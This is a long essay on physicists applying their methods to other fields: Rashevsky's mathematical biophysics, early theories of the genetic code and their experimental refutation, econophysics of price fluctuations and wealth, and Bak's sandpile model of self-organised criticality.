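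Warren Weaver, who ran the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences programme, collected opinions of Rashevsky's work. Winthrop Osterhout of the Rockefeller Institute read the 1934 paper and called Rashevsky "so ignorant of biology that he falls into frequent error", but still favoured supporting him if he worked with a competent biologist. The Danish biochemist Kaj Linderstrøm-Lang noticed that whenever Rashevsky could continue a calculation in several ways, he chose one because some experimental fact suggested it or because it made the mathematics simplest. These choices became more frequent as the calculation went on, and he increasingly made them for simplicity. Each step might look reasonable, but after a dozen of them the result described a cell that probably did not exist.

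Rashevsky found no such partner. Anton Carlson, the head of physiology at Chicago, reportedly walked into Rashevsky's office, saw only a desk and a chair, and asked where his apparatus was. Rashevsky is said to have replied, "What apparatus? I am a mathematical biologist."

### A journal of his own

By the late 1930s Rashevsky had students who needed somewhere to publish. The editor of the journal *Growth* told him that very few of its subscribers would appreciate their papers, so in 1939 Rashevsky founded and edited the *Bulletin of Mathematical Biophysics*. His own papers there did not go through the usual review. They covered many subjects, including cancer, the sizes of cities, the movement of snakes and relations between social classes. His former student Alvin Weinberg thought Rashevsky worked on too many subjects to test any of his models decisively.

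The journal kept the field alive, but it also meant that Rashevsky no longer had to persuade biologists. In Delbrück's circle of phage researchers, by contrast, anyone who made a claim could expect an experimenter to attack it.

Some of Rashevsky's work was tested, however. In *Mathematical biophysics*, a review of the enlarged edition of his main book, Rapoport (1950) reported that the new edition included far more experimental data than the first. Some of these data agreed with a relation Rashevsky had predicted between how fast a dividing cell lengthens and how fast it narrows. Rapoport counted Rashevsky among his influences and was a friendly judge, but Rashevsky had still made at least one prediction that could have failed. The agreement was weak evidence for Rashevsky's mechanism, because almost any theory of division has to predict that the cell gets longer and narrower.

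Historians disagree about why the group declined. The last Rockefeller grant ran out in 1952, and Weaver explained that the foundation paid for the early stages of a field and that Rashevsky by then had other backers. The university, whose new chancellor had inherited a large deficit, then cut the group from seven full-time members in June 1953 to three. Rashevsky's student Robert Rosen blamed politics, saying that congressional investigators had accused some members of communist leanings and Rashevsky refused to dismiss them. Evelyn Fox Keller thinks the discovery of the double helix was the most likely cause. Biologists' doubts surely made the group easier to cut, but the cuts are poor evidence of what biologists thought of the work. In 1950 Weaver had guessed that three quarters of well-informed scientists would want it to continue.

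The group also gave other people somewhere to work. In 1943 the *Bulletin* published a paper by Warren McCulloch, a neuropsychiatrist, and Walter Pitts, a young mathematician. Abraham (2002) explains in *(Physio)logical Circuits* that they treated a nerve cell as a device that either fires or does not, just as a statement is either true or false. A cell that needs two active inputs fires only if A *and* B fire, a cell that needs one fires if A *or* B fires, and an inhibitory input acts as *not*. Networks of such cells can therefore represent statements in logic. The paper strongly influenced computing, and later neural network models descend from it. McCulloch had spent years experimenting on animal brains at Yale, so the most influential paper in Rashevsky's journal came from the kind of partnership Osterhout had recommended to him.

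Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, found Rashevsky's book by accident in a library. In Web of Stories' *The influence of Nicholas Rashevsky's mathematical biophysics*, he describes it as a strong influence. The *Bulletin* still exists under a slightly different name. Mathematical biology is now a thriving field, though some people in it prefer not to be associated with Rashevsky.

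### Four letters and twenty amino acids

The genetic code looked like a much better problem for a theorist. A strand of DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, the bases A, C, G and T. A protein is a chain built from twenty standard kinds of amino acid. Watson and Crick's double helix allowed the bases to come in any order, so their order might determine the order of amino acids in proteins. The remaining question was which bases specify which amino acid.

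George Gamow, the cosmologist who had roomed with Delbrück in Copenhagen, wrote to Watson and Crick about this in July 1953. He ignored nearly all the chemistry and asked how to translate a text in four letters, the bases, into a text in twenty, the amino acids. Single bases can specify only 4 amino acids, and pairs only 4 × 4 = 16. Triplets can specify 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which is 44 more than needed. Gamow and others wanted a rule that would reduce 64 to exactly 20.

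Gamow knew little biochemistry at first. His list of the twenty amino acids wrongly included some rare ones and left out some that belonged (Searls 2010, *The Roots of Bioinformatics*). But the letter prompted Watson and Crick to draw up a better list that summer. In his account, reprinted in Science in the Classroom's *Can Crick crack the code?*, Crick identifies their list as the source of the set that biologists came to accept.

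### The diamond code

Gamow submitted his first solution in October 1953 and published it in 1954. Stegmann (2016) describes it as the first model of protein synthesis built on the double helix. Gamow noticed diamond-shaped pockets along the groove of the helix and proposed that each held one kind of amino acid. An enzyme would then join the amino acids into a protein.

Four bases surround each diamond-shaped pocket. The two at the sides are partners across the helix, where A always pairs with T and C with G. If turning the pocket end for end or side to side makes no difference to what fits inside, the side bases offer only two possibilities, an A–T pair or a C–G pair. The top and bottom bases offer ten, four in which they match and six in which they differ, so there are twenty combinations in all.

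It was a lovely result, and unlike much of Rashevsky's work it was easy to test. Neighbouring pockets share bases, so the code overlaps. If a strand runs ACGTC, the first amino acid depends on ACG, the second on CGT and the third on GTC. Two neighbouring amino acids therefore depend on only four bases, and there are 4⁴ = 256 possible sequences of four bases. Twenty amino acids can form 20 × 20 = 400 ordered pairs, so any overlapping code of this kind must rule out at least 144 of them. Protein chemists could refute it by finding more than 256 different pairs.

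The few sequences then available soon ruled out Gamow's code, but it had prompted others to propose their own. He organised the RNA Tie Club, an informal group with one member for each amino acid, who wore matching ties and sent each other unpublished notes. (RNA is a chemical relative of DNA that carries a gene's message to the place where the cell makes proteins. It has the base U where DNA has T.) In a 1954 letter, Gamow attributed one scheme to Edward Teller, a physicist from the weapons programme, who proposed that each amino acid depends on two bases and on the size of the amino acid before it. Gamow and the biologist Martynas Yčas also ran hundreds of hours of simulations on MANIAC, a computer built for weapons research at Los Alamos, partly to try to save overlapping codes.

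Sydney Brenner, a South African biologist, ruled out all fully overlapping codes in 1957, as *How the genetic code was cracked* (2011) recounts. In such a code, the triplet after ACG must begin with CG, so only four triplets can follow it. An amino acid with one triplet can then be followed by at most four different amino acids, and one that is followed by nine in known proteins needs at least three triplets. Brenner counted the neighbours in the published protein sequences, worked out the minimum number of triplets each amino acid needed and added these up. The total was more than 64, the number of possible triplets.

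Brenner's proof is the best piece of pure theory in this story. It covered every possible assignment of triplets at once, without requiring any knowledge of the cell's machinery. But it depended on data from chemists such as Frederick Sanger, who had spent years working out the order of amino acids in insulin.

### The code without commas

If triplets do not overlap, the cell needs some way to find where each one begins. The strand ACGUCA gives ACG and UCA when read from the first base, but CGU when read from the second. In *Comma-less Codes*, a note to the RNA Tie Club that they published in a journal the next year, Crick, Griffith and Orgel (1956) considered a code in which reading from the wrong starting point would give only meaningless triplets.

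This requirement severely limits the number of usable triplets.

- AAA cannot stand for an amino acid. Two of those amino acids in a row would give AAAAAA, in which AAA also appears in the wrong positions. The same goes for CCC, GGG and UUU, which leaves 60 triplets.
- If ACG stands for an amino acid, two in a row give ACGACG, which also contains CGA and GAC. Those two must therefore be nonsense.
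- The 60 triplets fall into groups of three such rotations, and each group can supply at most one meaningful triplet. Since 60/3 = 20, the code can specify at most twenty amino acids.

Crick, who had trained as a physicist, and the theoretical chemists John Griffith and Leslie Orgel also had to show that a code could reach this limit. Their example amounts to putting the four bases in any fixed order and allowing a triplet only if its second base comes later in that order than its first, and its third comes no later than its second. Exactly twenty triplets satisfy this rule. A triplet read one place late begins with the last two bases of an allowed triplet, so its second base comes no later than its first, which breaks the rule. A triplet read two places late ends with the first two bases of the next allowed triplet, so its third base comes later than its second, which also breaks the rule.

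People understandably believed this theory, since one simple requirement explained how the cell keeps its place and also gave the right number, with nothing to adjust. Searls calls it "immensely appealing".

But 20 was an easy number to reach. Gamow had derived it from the symmetry of a diamond. By 1955 he and Yčas had derived it again from a code in which the order of bases within a triplet does not matter. Such a code has 4 combinations with all letters alike, 12 with two alike and 4 with all different, for a total of 20. These three theories contradicted one another, so at least two had hit the right number by luck. The number was also known in advance, and a theorist who tried several rules would naturally keep the one that gave it.

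Crick and colleagues were more careful than many of their readers. Their note opens with Francis Bacon's warning that "the subtlety of nature is greater many times than the subtlety of argument". They mentioned a simpler possibility, that the cell starts at one end and fills each position in turn, and set it aside only because there was no evidence either way. They concluded that their result might have some biological importance and that "in any case it makes a nice problem". According to the Wellcome Collection, they had forty copies of the note made.

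### Poly-U

Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei were biochemists at the US National Institutes of Health, and neither belonged to the RNA Tie Club. In 1961 they broke open *E. coli* bacteria and prepared an extract that could still make protein in a test tube. They added an artificial RNA made only of repeated U's. Each tube contained all the amino acids, but a different one was radioactive in each, so radioactive protein would show which amino acid the RNA coded for. The protein they obtained was a chain of phenylalanine.

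The comma-free code required UUU to be nonsense whichever twenty triplets it used, so a single experiment had refuted every version of the theory. Later work showed that AAA, CCC and GGG also code for amino acids.

The real code is much less tidy than any of the proposals. Of the 64 triplets, 61 stand for amino acids and the other three mark the end of a protein, so the spare triplets that the theorists had tried to explain away are in use. Only methionine and tryptophan have a single triplet each. The other amino acids have more than one. Aspartic acid, for example, is specified by both GAU and GAC, and three amino acids have six triplets each. The cell finds a starting point and reads in threes from there, much as in the possibility that Crick and colleagues had set aside.

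There is also no obvious mathematical reason for the number twenty. Crick later suggested that the code was a "frozen accident", settled early in evolution and then too dangerous to change because any change would alter nearly every protein at once. Brian Hayes objects in *Ode to the Code* that the code is not completely frozen. Some protozoa, bacteria and structures inside cells use slightly different codes, so natural selection may have had a chance to improve it. Both explanations are historical, as Delbrück had warned in 1949 that explanations in biology might be.

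### What survived

Zimmer calls Gamow's answer "wildly wrong" but credits it with prompting others to crack the code. That credit seems fair for the members of the club but rather generous for others, since Nirenberg and Matthaei's experiment used none of the theoretical codes. Gamow's lasting contribution was the question. He separated the relation between the two sequences from the chemistry that carries it out, and biologists still describe the code in those terms.

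Crick's adaptor hypothesis, which he sent to the club in 1955, did better than any of the codes. He saw no reason why amino acids should fit into pockets in DNA or RNA, so he proposed that each one first joins a small adaptor molecule that recognises the right bases. Biochemists soon found these molecules, now called transfer RNA. The hypothesis did not explain why the code uses 20 amino acids, or determine which triplets go with which amino acid, since adaptors could in principle match any triplet with any amino acid. But it was based on chemistry and gave experimenters something to look for.

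The strongest evidence for triplets came from an experiment that Crick, Brenner and two colleagues published at the end of 1961. They used the phage T4, one of the viruses on which Delbrück's group had standardised, and a chemical that adds or removes single bases. Take the message CAT CAT CAT CAT. Adding a G after the first two letters turns it into CAG TCA TCA TCA, and everything after the insertion is wrong. Removing a base a little further on corrects the rest. They found that adding one or two bases ruined the gene, but adding three close together often left it working. The cell must therefore read the bases in threes (or, less plausibly, in some multiple of three) from a fixed start.

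The garbled stretch between the changes also had to produce some protein, so most triplets must specify an amino acid, whereas in a comma-free code most would be nonsense. Crick had helped to refute his own theory by crossing viruses and looking at plaques. The crosses could not show which triplet stood for which amino acid, and biochemists spent the next five years working that out through experiments.

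## Econophysics

Econophysics is the study of markets and economies with methods from statistical physics, the branch of physics that studies how large numbers of atoms behave together. The physicists who moved into finance in the 1990s had millions of recorded prices to work with, whereas Rashevsky had almost no experiments to check his equations against and Gamow had a handful of protein sequences. Some of these physicists had met economists at a conference in Santa Fe in 1987, but most entered the field in the mid-1990s, when they could buy two years of trades in the three main US stock markets on a set of 24 CD-ROMs.

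The most influential group worked at Boston University under Eugene Stanley, an expert on phase transitions. According to Roehner's *Fifteen years of econophysics* (2010), Stanley first used the word "econophysics" in the title of a talk in Kolkata in 1995. He also edited *Physica A*, a physics journal that published hundreds of econophysics papers. Like Rashevsky's *Bulletin*, it let the newcomers publish without persuading referees from the field they were entering. Roehner counts this as a freedom, but it also made the work easy for economists to ignore. While visiting Harvard's economics department in 1998, Roehner told his host about the group a few kilometres away, and the remark "did not attract the slightest attention".

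### From cotton prices to the cubic law

In 1963 the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot showed that cotton prices did not follow the Brownian motion that the simplest market models assume. Large price changes were far too common for a normal distribution (the bell curve), so he proposed a Lévy distribution instead. Changes that follow a Lévy distribution keep the same shape when added together, so monthly price changes look like daily ones on a larger scale. The tails of the distribution follow a power law with an exponent below 2, so its variance is infinite. The measured variance never converges as more data is collected, because a bigger change eventually occurs and dominates it.

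Economists argued about this proposal for the next thirty years. By the early 1990s they had better methods for studying the tails alone, and with these they estimated an exponent above 2, which ruled out the Lévy distribution. The economist Thomas Lux (2008), in *Applications of Statistical Physics in Finance and Economics*, points out that physicists then repeated the argument more quickly. In a well-known 1995 paper, Rosario Mantegna and Stanley studied the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, from 1984 to 1989. They found that a Lévy distribution fitted the centre of the data, but that the far tails fell off roughly exponentially.

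Three years later the Boston group had far more data and a different answer. Mandelbrot had about 2,000 data points, according to *On the nature of the stock market*. Gopikrishnan, Meyer and colleagues (1998), in *Inverse Cubic Law for the Distribution of Stock Price Variations*, used 40 million. They measured how much the share price of each of the 1,000 largest US companies changed every five minutes for two years, and divided each change by that company's typical change. They then counted how many changes were at least a given size. The count fell with size as a power law, with an exponent of 3.1 for rises and 2.84 for falls, over a range from two to a hundred standard deviations.

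With an exponent of 3, a move at least twice as large is 2³ = 8 times rarer. Under the normal distribution, a move of ten standard deviations is about 40 quadrillion times rarer than a move of five. A bank that uses the normal distribution to estimate its risk of ruin will therefore underestimate it by an enormous factor. An exponent of 3 also makes the variance finite, so changes over longer periods should slowly approach the normal distribution, as is observed.

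This is the best-known of finance's stylised facts, which are statistical regularities that hold across many data sets and that people state without a theory of their cause. Another is that volatility, the typical size of price moves, comes in clusters. Whether a share rose today barely helps predict whether it will rise tomorrow, but a large move today makes a large move tomorrow more likely. Lux gives a typical exponent of 0.3 for how this association fades with time, so it is still half as strong after ten times the delay. Here too economists found this first, in 1993, and physicists found it independently four years later.

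Researchers disagree about how universal the cubic law is. Lux wrote in 2008 that researchers had confirmed power-law tails "without any apparent exception", with exponents close to 3. In *Financial Return Distributions* (2021), Watorek, Kwapień and Drożdż studied shares, currencies, commodities and cryptocurrencies from 2017 to 2020 and found the cubic law a fair reference for periods of up to a few minutes. But they cite many assets with other exponents or no power law at all, and conclude that nobody should call the cubic pattern a law.

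Newer work hasn't settled the exponent's value. *Estimating the tail index of Pareto-type distributions from geometric records* (2026) finds daily changes in the Dow Jones index from 1985 to 2025 consistent with an exponent of 3. *Does the Power-Law Advantage in the Tails Outweigh the Global q-Gaussian Description?* (2026) warns that the estimate depends on where the analyst decides the tail begins, especially when the data contain few large moves. Fat tails are beyond serious doubt, and an exponent of 3 is a good approximation for many markets.

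### The square-root law of market impact

A fund that buys a lot of shares pushes up the price it pays. To limit this, it splits the order into many small pieces and trades them over hours or days. Econophysicists found that the average effect of the whole order follows a simple formula:

price move ≈ c × daily volatility × √(order size / daily volume),

where c is a number near 1. Take a share whose price typically moves 2 per cent in a day, and an order equal to 1 per cent of the shares traded daily. The square root of 0.01 is 0.1, so the order moves the price by roughly 0.2 per cent. An order four times as large moves it by only 0.4 per cent.

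Buying moves the price in proportion to the square root of the volume bought, so the first 1 per cent of volume moves it as much as the next 3 per cent. This is odd, because one would expect four times the buying to have four times the effect. Some physicists argued that the exponent is universal, at one half in every market, while others expected it to vary from share to share.

Testing these views against each other required records of who placed each order, which exchanges rarely release. Sato and Kanazawa obtained such records for the whole Tokyo Stock Exchange from January 2012 to November 2019 and analyzed them in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (2024, published in a journal in 2025). They grouped each trader's successive purchases, or successive sales, into one large order and measured the exponent for every stock with more than 100,000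 such orders. A change in the trading system split the data into two periods, which gave 2,299 measurements in all.

The exponents averaged 0.489 with a standard deviation of 0.071. To test whether that spread was real, Sato and Kanazawa simulated prices that obeyed an exact square root plus random noise, and measured the exponent in the same way. The simulated exponents also averaged 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.062. Limited data can therefore explain nearly all the variation between shares and the small shortfall from 0.5. The result also held for 1,293 individual traders, though with more scatter.

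The same data refuted a popular explanation of the cubic law. The economist Xavier Gabaix, working with members of the Boston group, had derived the law from the sizes of large investors. In US data, the volume traded follows a power law with an exponent of about 1.5. If price impact grows as the square root of volume, a price move twice as large takes four times the volume, which is 4^1.5 = 8 times rarer, as the cubic law requires. The theory also predicted that each share's impact exponent would equal the exponent of its order sizes minus 1. A typical share, with an order-size exponent of 1.5, should have an impact exponent of 0.5, but a share with 1.7 should have 0.7.

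Sato and Kanazawa found no such relation. The theory predicted the average correctly but was wrong for individual shares, much as the comma-free code gave the right number of amino acids but the wrong triplets. Sato and Kanazawa also rejected a rival theory that based its prediction on how many pieces traders split their orders into.

This leaves the cause of the square-root law open. Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Order Splitting and Liquidity Replenishment Are Jointly Necessary for the Square-Root Law*, simulated a market calibrated to Tokyo data and concluded that the law holds only if traders split their orders and new offers replace the ones they use up. There is also little comparably complete evidence from other exchanges, although Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, reports the same law for one large US company. The cause of the cubic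 law is also unsettled. *Towards Realistic and Interpretable Market Simulations* (2025) notes that nobody had measured how much each proposed cause contributes or how the causes interact.

Even so, the Tokyo study is the best evidence so far for universality, in the physicist's sense, in a social system. As with magnets, only the exponent seems to be universal. The factor c differs between shares, and a fund needs to know c as well as the exponent to estimate what a trade will cost.

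### Money as energy

Physicists had less success when they moved from prices to wealth. In a gas, molecules collide and exchange energy at random while the total stays fixed. In 2000 Adrian Drăgulescu and Victor Yakovenko proposed treating money the same way. In their model, people meet in random pairs, one pays the other a random sum, and nobody creates or destroys money.

Let p(m) be the share of people who hold an amount m. Once the distribution has stopped changing, and if the trading rule favours neither direction, trades that take two people from m₁ and m₂ to m₁ − d and m₂ + d must be as common as trades that take them back. So

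p(m₁) × p(m₂) = p(m₁ − d) × p(m₂ + d).

The two sides have the same total amount of money, so the product can depend only on that total. Only an exponential function behaves this way, because multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. The result is

p(m) = (1/T) × e^(−m/T),

where T is the average amount of money per person and plays the part that temperature plays in a gas.

Everyone in this model starts equal and has the same chances, yet the richest tenth end up with 33 per cent of the money and the median person has 69 per cent of the average. It works well as a metaphorical model because it shows that luck alone can produce a lot of inequality.

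Under an exponential distribution, however, billionaires would be practically impossible. The share of people with more than twenty times the average wealth is e^(−20), or about two in a billion, so a country of 300 million would usually have no such person. Real fortunes have a power-law tail, called a Pareto tail after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Later models produced this tail by letting people save different fractions of their money or wealth grow at random rates. Yakovenko and colleagues also argued that the exponential fits the incomes of most Americans and that only the top few per cent follow a power law.

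The economists Gallegati, Keen, Lux and Ormerod make a more basic objection in *Worrying trends in econophysics* (2006). They argue that industrial economies generate income through production, which these models leave out. A factory that makes more shoes adds to total income, but in the models one person can gain only if another loses. Yakovenko defends the models by distinguishing money from wealth. A baker can make bread but can't print banknotes, so ordinary people only pass money among themselves. That is a fair point about cash, but banks create money whenever they lend. McCauley, a physicist who otherwise defended the field, called conservation of money "a silly assumption" for the modern economy.

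The sociologist John Angle had published a similar model of random exchange in 1986, and the physicists rediscovered much of it.

Bouchaud (2026), in *Mandelbrot, Financial Markets and the Origins of "Econophysics"*, makes the more modest case for wealth models, that they identify mechanisms that produce Pareto tails under broad conditions. By that standard, random growth is a better candidate than random exchange because it doesn't require total wealth to be fixed. But as with any power law, economists can't tell from the shape of the tail which mechanism made people rich.

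### Predicting crashes

From the mid-1990s, Didier Sornette, a physicist who had studied earthquakes and how materials break, argued with several colleagues that a market bubble resembles a system approaching a critical point. In their account, traders copy one another, the copying spreads, and eventually a small disturbance can make them all sell at once. Investors who see the danger growing stay in the market only if prices rise faster and faster to compensate them.

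The formula sets the logarithm of the price equal to a final value minus a power of the time left until a critical date, plus an oscillation that speeds up as the date approaches. For example, the oscillation's peaks might come 80, 40, 20 and 10 days before that date, each gap half as long as the one before. Fitting the formula to a price chart means choosing seven numbers, including the critical date. In the model, the bubble is most likely to end on that date, but it can also end gently or burst early, which makes a failed forecast harder to recognise.

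Sornette is one of the few people in this field who have published forecasts in advance. In January 1999, with Tokyo's Nikkei index at a 14-year low, he and Anders Johansen used a related formula to predict a rise to about 20,500 within a year. The forecast was unpopular but did well, with the index ending 1999 near 19,000. In 2002 Sornette and Wei-Xing Zhou expected the slump in US shares to continue into 2004 after a temporary recovery, but the S&P 500 rose by about a quarter in 2003 and kept its gains. In July 2009 Sornette's group announced that a stock market bubble in Shanghai would probably end between 17 and 27 July. The market peaked on 4 August and lost more than a fifth of its value that month.

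Later in 2009, his group began publishing a digital fingerprint of each forecast document and releasing the document itself six months later, so that anyone could check that the group hadn't changed it. This was a good way to keep hindsight out of the forecasts, but each round contained only a few. A method that gives many warnings will sometimes be right, so its record means little without a count of its false alarms.

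Tests by other researchers were mostly unfavourable, and Lux titled the part of his review on the theory "Problematic Prophecies". In 2006 James Feigenbaum, who had co-written one of the first papers on the pattern, and George Chang examined US share prices before the crash of October 1987. They found that the data contained almost no information about the oscillations, the most distinctive part of the theory. David Brée and Nathan Joseph studied 11 crashes in Hong Kong between 1970 and 2008. The fitted numbers fell within Sornette and Johansen's ranges for only seven of them. Brée and Joseph thought the formula could have predicted the fall of 2008, but they rejected its proposed mechanism.

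A formula with seven adjustable parameters will fit many steep price rises, and there have been few large crashes to test it on. By contrast, the cubic law and the square-root law were supported by data from millions of trades.

### "Worrying trends" and the replies

"Worrying trends in econophysics", a critique published in *Physica A* by four economists sympathetic to the field, credits physicists with a real discovery about correlations between shares. An investor who spreads money over 500 shares needs to know how each pair moves together, which means estimating nearly 125,000 correlations, often from only a few years of prices. Physicists used random matrix theory, first applied to the energy levels of atomic nuclei, to work out what a table of these correlations would look like if it were pure noise. Most of the actual table looked like noise, which is a serious problem for standard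 methods of choosing a portfolio.

"Worrying Trends in Econophysics" complained that physicists did not know the economics literature, resisted rigorous statistics, expected universal laws everywhere and borrowed models in which some quantity is conserved.

McCauley largely conceded the last two points. By his figures, the exponents for price tails range from about 2 to 7 depending on the market, and he saw "no reason at all to expect universality" in social behaviour. The Tokyo results now suggest that he conceded too much. He added that the leading groups had never assumed that money is conserved.

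McCauley rejected the first two complaints. He wrote that physicists were safer ignoring the standard textbooks, because nobody had properly tested the assumptions in them, and that the main reason to read earlier economists was to avoid repeating their mistakes. That reason would have been enough to justify reading them, since economists had already found the Lévy distribution inadequate by the time physicists took it up. McCauley also accused economists of choosing a model and then forcing the data to fit it, whereas his own group started from the data. But a model built from the data still needs to be tested because, as he admitted, many different models can fit the same histogram.

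In *Why Oh Why Can't We Have Better Econophysics?*, Shalizi (2007) says the economists were too kind. Shalizi, a statistician who trained as a statistical physicist, says that statistical physicists learn no statistics, despite the name. They mostly analyse their own simulations, and can run them for longer if the results are unclear. Financial data are so plentiful that rough methods often work on them too, but these methods fail on the sparser data in the rest of economics. Shalizi also attributes physicists' belief that details don't matter to the theory of phase transitions. His example is the minority game, a simplified market in which players try to choose whichever of two options fewer people pick. Physicists wrote very many papers about it without checking whether its players decide as people do in experiments. Bouchaud considers the game one of the field's best models, but only as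 a metaphor.

Roehner, a supporter of the field, makes a related complaint. Physicists have proposed many different market models that all reproduce the basic features of price changes. Since none offers a further prediction to test, nobody can tell which is right.

Ormerod (2016), who co-wrote the original critique, found in *Ten years after "Worrying trends in econophysics"* that ignorance of the literature and weak statistics were still keeping economists away from the field. He added that physicists seemed to think good science would be recognised on its own merits, and paid too little attention to what policy makers want and are rewarded for.

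In 2019 Bouchaud judged that thirty years of econophysics had produced many papers, perhaps not many very good ones, and "certainly too much" bad work. He also blamed economists for making conversation difficult by insisting on rational agents and efficient markets. He thought the 2008 financial crisis had made them more willing to listen, and he wanted universities to teach physics and economics together from an early stage. In his 2026 essay he warns that Mandelbrot's once heretical ideas are now commonplace in the field, and that the fashion for power laws could become another dogma if researchers stop testing them.

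Traders have been much more receptive to econophysics than academic economists have. Bouchaud works at Capital Fund Management, an investment firm. Large investors can use the square-root law to estimate what a big order will cost.

Economists have taken up some of the physicists' favourite subjects when an economist did the work. Gabaix's paper with the Boston physicists appeared in a leading economics journal in 2006, long before the Tokyo data counted against its theory of impact. In 2011 he published a theory of why economies fluctuate so much. If a million equal firms each had independent fluctuations of 10 per cent, total output would vary by only about 0.01 per cent, because the changes would nearly cancel. But firm sizes follow a power law, so a few companies are enormous. If one of them produces 2 per cent of a country's output, a 10 per cent fall in its production lowers the total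 by 0.2 per cent. Economists can check the idea by measuring how much of each boom or slump comes from the largest firms.

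## Complexity science: the sandpile model and the Santa Fe Institute

Complexity science is the study of systems, such as ecosystems, brains and economies, whose many interacting parts together do things that no single part does. Researchers in the field have never agreed on how to define complexity. *Econophysics and Economic Complexity* (Rosser, 2008) mentions that the physicist Seth Lloyd had collected 45 definitions by 1997. Two of the field's best-known lines of work began in 1987. In July three physicists published a computer model of something like a pile of sand and suggested that it explained patterns throughout nature. In September physicists and economists met at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico to discuss whether physicists' ideas could improve economics.

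### The sandpile rule

Per Bak, a Danish physicist at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, worked on the model with two younger colleagues, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld. They wanted to explain 1/f noise and fractals. In 1/f noise, the slower a fluctuation is, the stronger it is. Researchers had found this pattern in electrical resistors, starlight and the flow of the Nile. Fractals are shapes, such as coastlines, that look much the same at any magnification.

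Both patterns involve power laws, which physicists knew from critical points. But a magnet reaches its critical point only if someone sets the temperature precisely, and no one makes such adjustments to a natural system like the Nile. Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld (1987), in *Self-Organized Criticality*, proposed that many systems move to a critical point by themselves.

Their model is a square grid with a number on each site. Strictly, the number stands for the local slope of the pile, but it is easier to think of it as a count of grains. In the version most people now run, you drop one grain at a time on a random site. If a site has more than three grains, it topples, losing four and giving one to each of its four neighbours:

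z(x, y) → z(x, y) − 4, and each neighbour's z → z + 1.

Grains that cross the edge disappear. A toppling may push a neighbour above three grains, so that it topples too. You drop the next grain only once every site has three or fewer.

Take a three-by-three grid whose centre has three grains, and drop a fourth on it:

```
1 3 2      1 4 2      2 0 4      2 1 0
2 4 3  →   3 0 4  →   3 2 0  →   3 2 1
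1 2 1      1 3 1      1 3 2      1 3 2
```

The centre topples, bringing the sites above it and to its right up to four grains each. Those two topple, each losing one grain over the edge, and together they raise the top right corner to four. The corner topples and loses two grains over the edge, and the avalanche stops after four topplings. If the grain had landed in the bottom right corner instead, nothing would have toppled.

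### Why nobody has to tune it

Suppose each toppling sets off 0.9 others on average. An avalanche then has 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 topplings on average. At 0.99 the average is 100, and at exactly 1 the sum grows without limit. That is the critical point, where avalanches have no typical size and only the edge of the grid limits them. The sum is a simplification, because topplings in the sandpile are not independent, but it explains why power laws appear at the critical point and not on either side of it.

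The pile reaches its critical state because it loses grains only at the edges. When grains are sparse, avalanches are small and few reach an edge, so grains accumulate. As the density rises, avalanches get larger and carry more grains off the grid, so the density settles at an intermediate level. On a large grid it averages 2.125 grains per site, according to *25 Years of Self-Organized Criticality* (Watkins, Pruessner and colleagues, 2015). Many sites are well short of toppling, so the next grain may do nothing, but it may also set off a very large avalanche.

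A minority of very large avalanches must account for most of the topplings in the sandpile. In the long run, every grain added has to leave over an edge. On a 100 by 100 grid, a grain that wanders at random takes about 1,400 steps on average to get out. Each toppling moves four grains one step each, so the pile needs an average of about 350 topplings for every grain added. Yet more than half the added grains land on a site with room for them and cause no toppling.

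This shows that avalanche sizes vary enormously, but not that they follow a power law. Bak and colleagues' evidence for a power law was a simulation on a 50-by-50 grid. When they plotted the frequency of avalanches against their size on logarithmic axes, the points fell roughly on a straight line over a hundredfold range of sizes. The exponent was 0.98, so an avalanche ten times as large was about ten times rarer. The tests of supposed power laws described earlier showed that other distributions can also look straight over such a range.

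The sandpile turned out to be a poor example of self-organised criticality. Watkins and colleagues report that later simulations never fully determined how its avalanche sizes scale, and that its noise was closer to 1/f² than to 1/f. In 1991 the physicist Subhrangshu Manna introduced a variant in which grains move to randomly chosen neighbours. Its power laws are much cleaner, so self-organised criticality does occur in computer models. Some physicists still objected that waiting for each avalanche to finish before dropping the next grain is a kind of tuning.

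### What Bak thought it explained

Bak and colleagues wrote in 1987 that their arguments "do not depend on the details of the physical system at hand". In *Self-organized criticality*, Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld (1988) compared their grid to the Ising model of a magnet and mentioned ecosystems, economics and share prices as possible applications. Bak spent much of the next decade on such applications and published a popular book, *How Nature Works*, in 1996.

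Earthquakes were the most natural candidate. The Earth's plates build up stress slowly, friction holds a fault until the stress passes a threshold, and a slip in one place adds stress to the rock next to it. But seismologists had known since the 1940s that the frequency of earthquakes falls with size roughly as a power law, so reproducing that law was not a new prediction. In 1989 Bak and Tang concluded that there was "virtually no hope for ever making specific predictions" about earthquakes. Bak later qualified this because earthquakes in such models cluster in time and space, which forecasters can use.

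In 1993, Bak and Kim Sneppen proposed a model of extinction that puts species in a ring and gives each a random fitness between 0 and 1. At every step, the least fit species and its two neighbours get new random numbers. After a while, nearly all the numbers are above about 0.67, and changes come in bursts of all sizes with quiet periods between them. Bak concluded that mass extinctions need no outside cause such as an asteroid. The model shows only that they could happen without one, and geologists have good evidence of an asteroid impact at the end of the age of the dinosaurs.

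Bak worked with the economists José Scheinkman and Michael Woodford on a model of firms that order supplies from one another. Each firm keeps a small stock and places an order only when it runs out, so one customer's purchase can set off a long chain of production or none at all. Bak also thought that brains organise themselves to a critical point, and researchers have tested that idea more than most of the others.

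In 2015, Watkins and colleagues separated the modest claim that some systems tune themselves to a phase transition from the much broader claims that all fractals or all power laws arise this way. The broader claims have long been known to be wrong, and they found no unquestioned evidence even for the modest one outside computer models. They write that people came to believe there was more evidence because, once researchers accepted self-organised criticality as the explanation of power laws, some began to count every new power law as evidence for it.

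Bak and his collaborators did not always know, or acknowledge, what others had done. Pruessner notes in *The Physics of Fractals* that the 1987 paper cites only five earlier works. Physicists had already proposed several explanations of 1/f noise, but Bak's group considered them too narrow. In 1995 Bak and Sneppen told biologists that their field had no theory of the large-scale consequences of Darwin's principles, and Bak later published an essay called "Is biology too difficult for biologists?" Watkins and colleagues, who are generally sympathetic, say such behaviour contributed to a notion of "physicist hubris".

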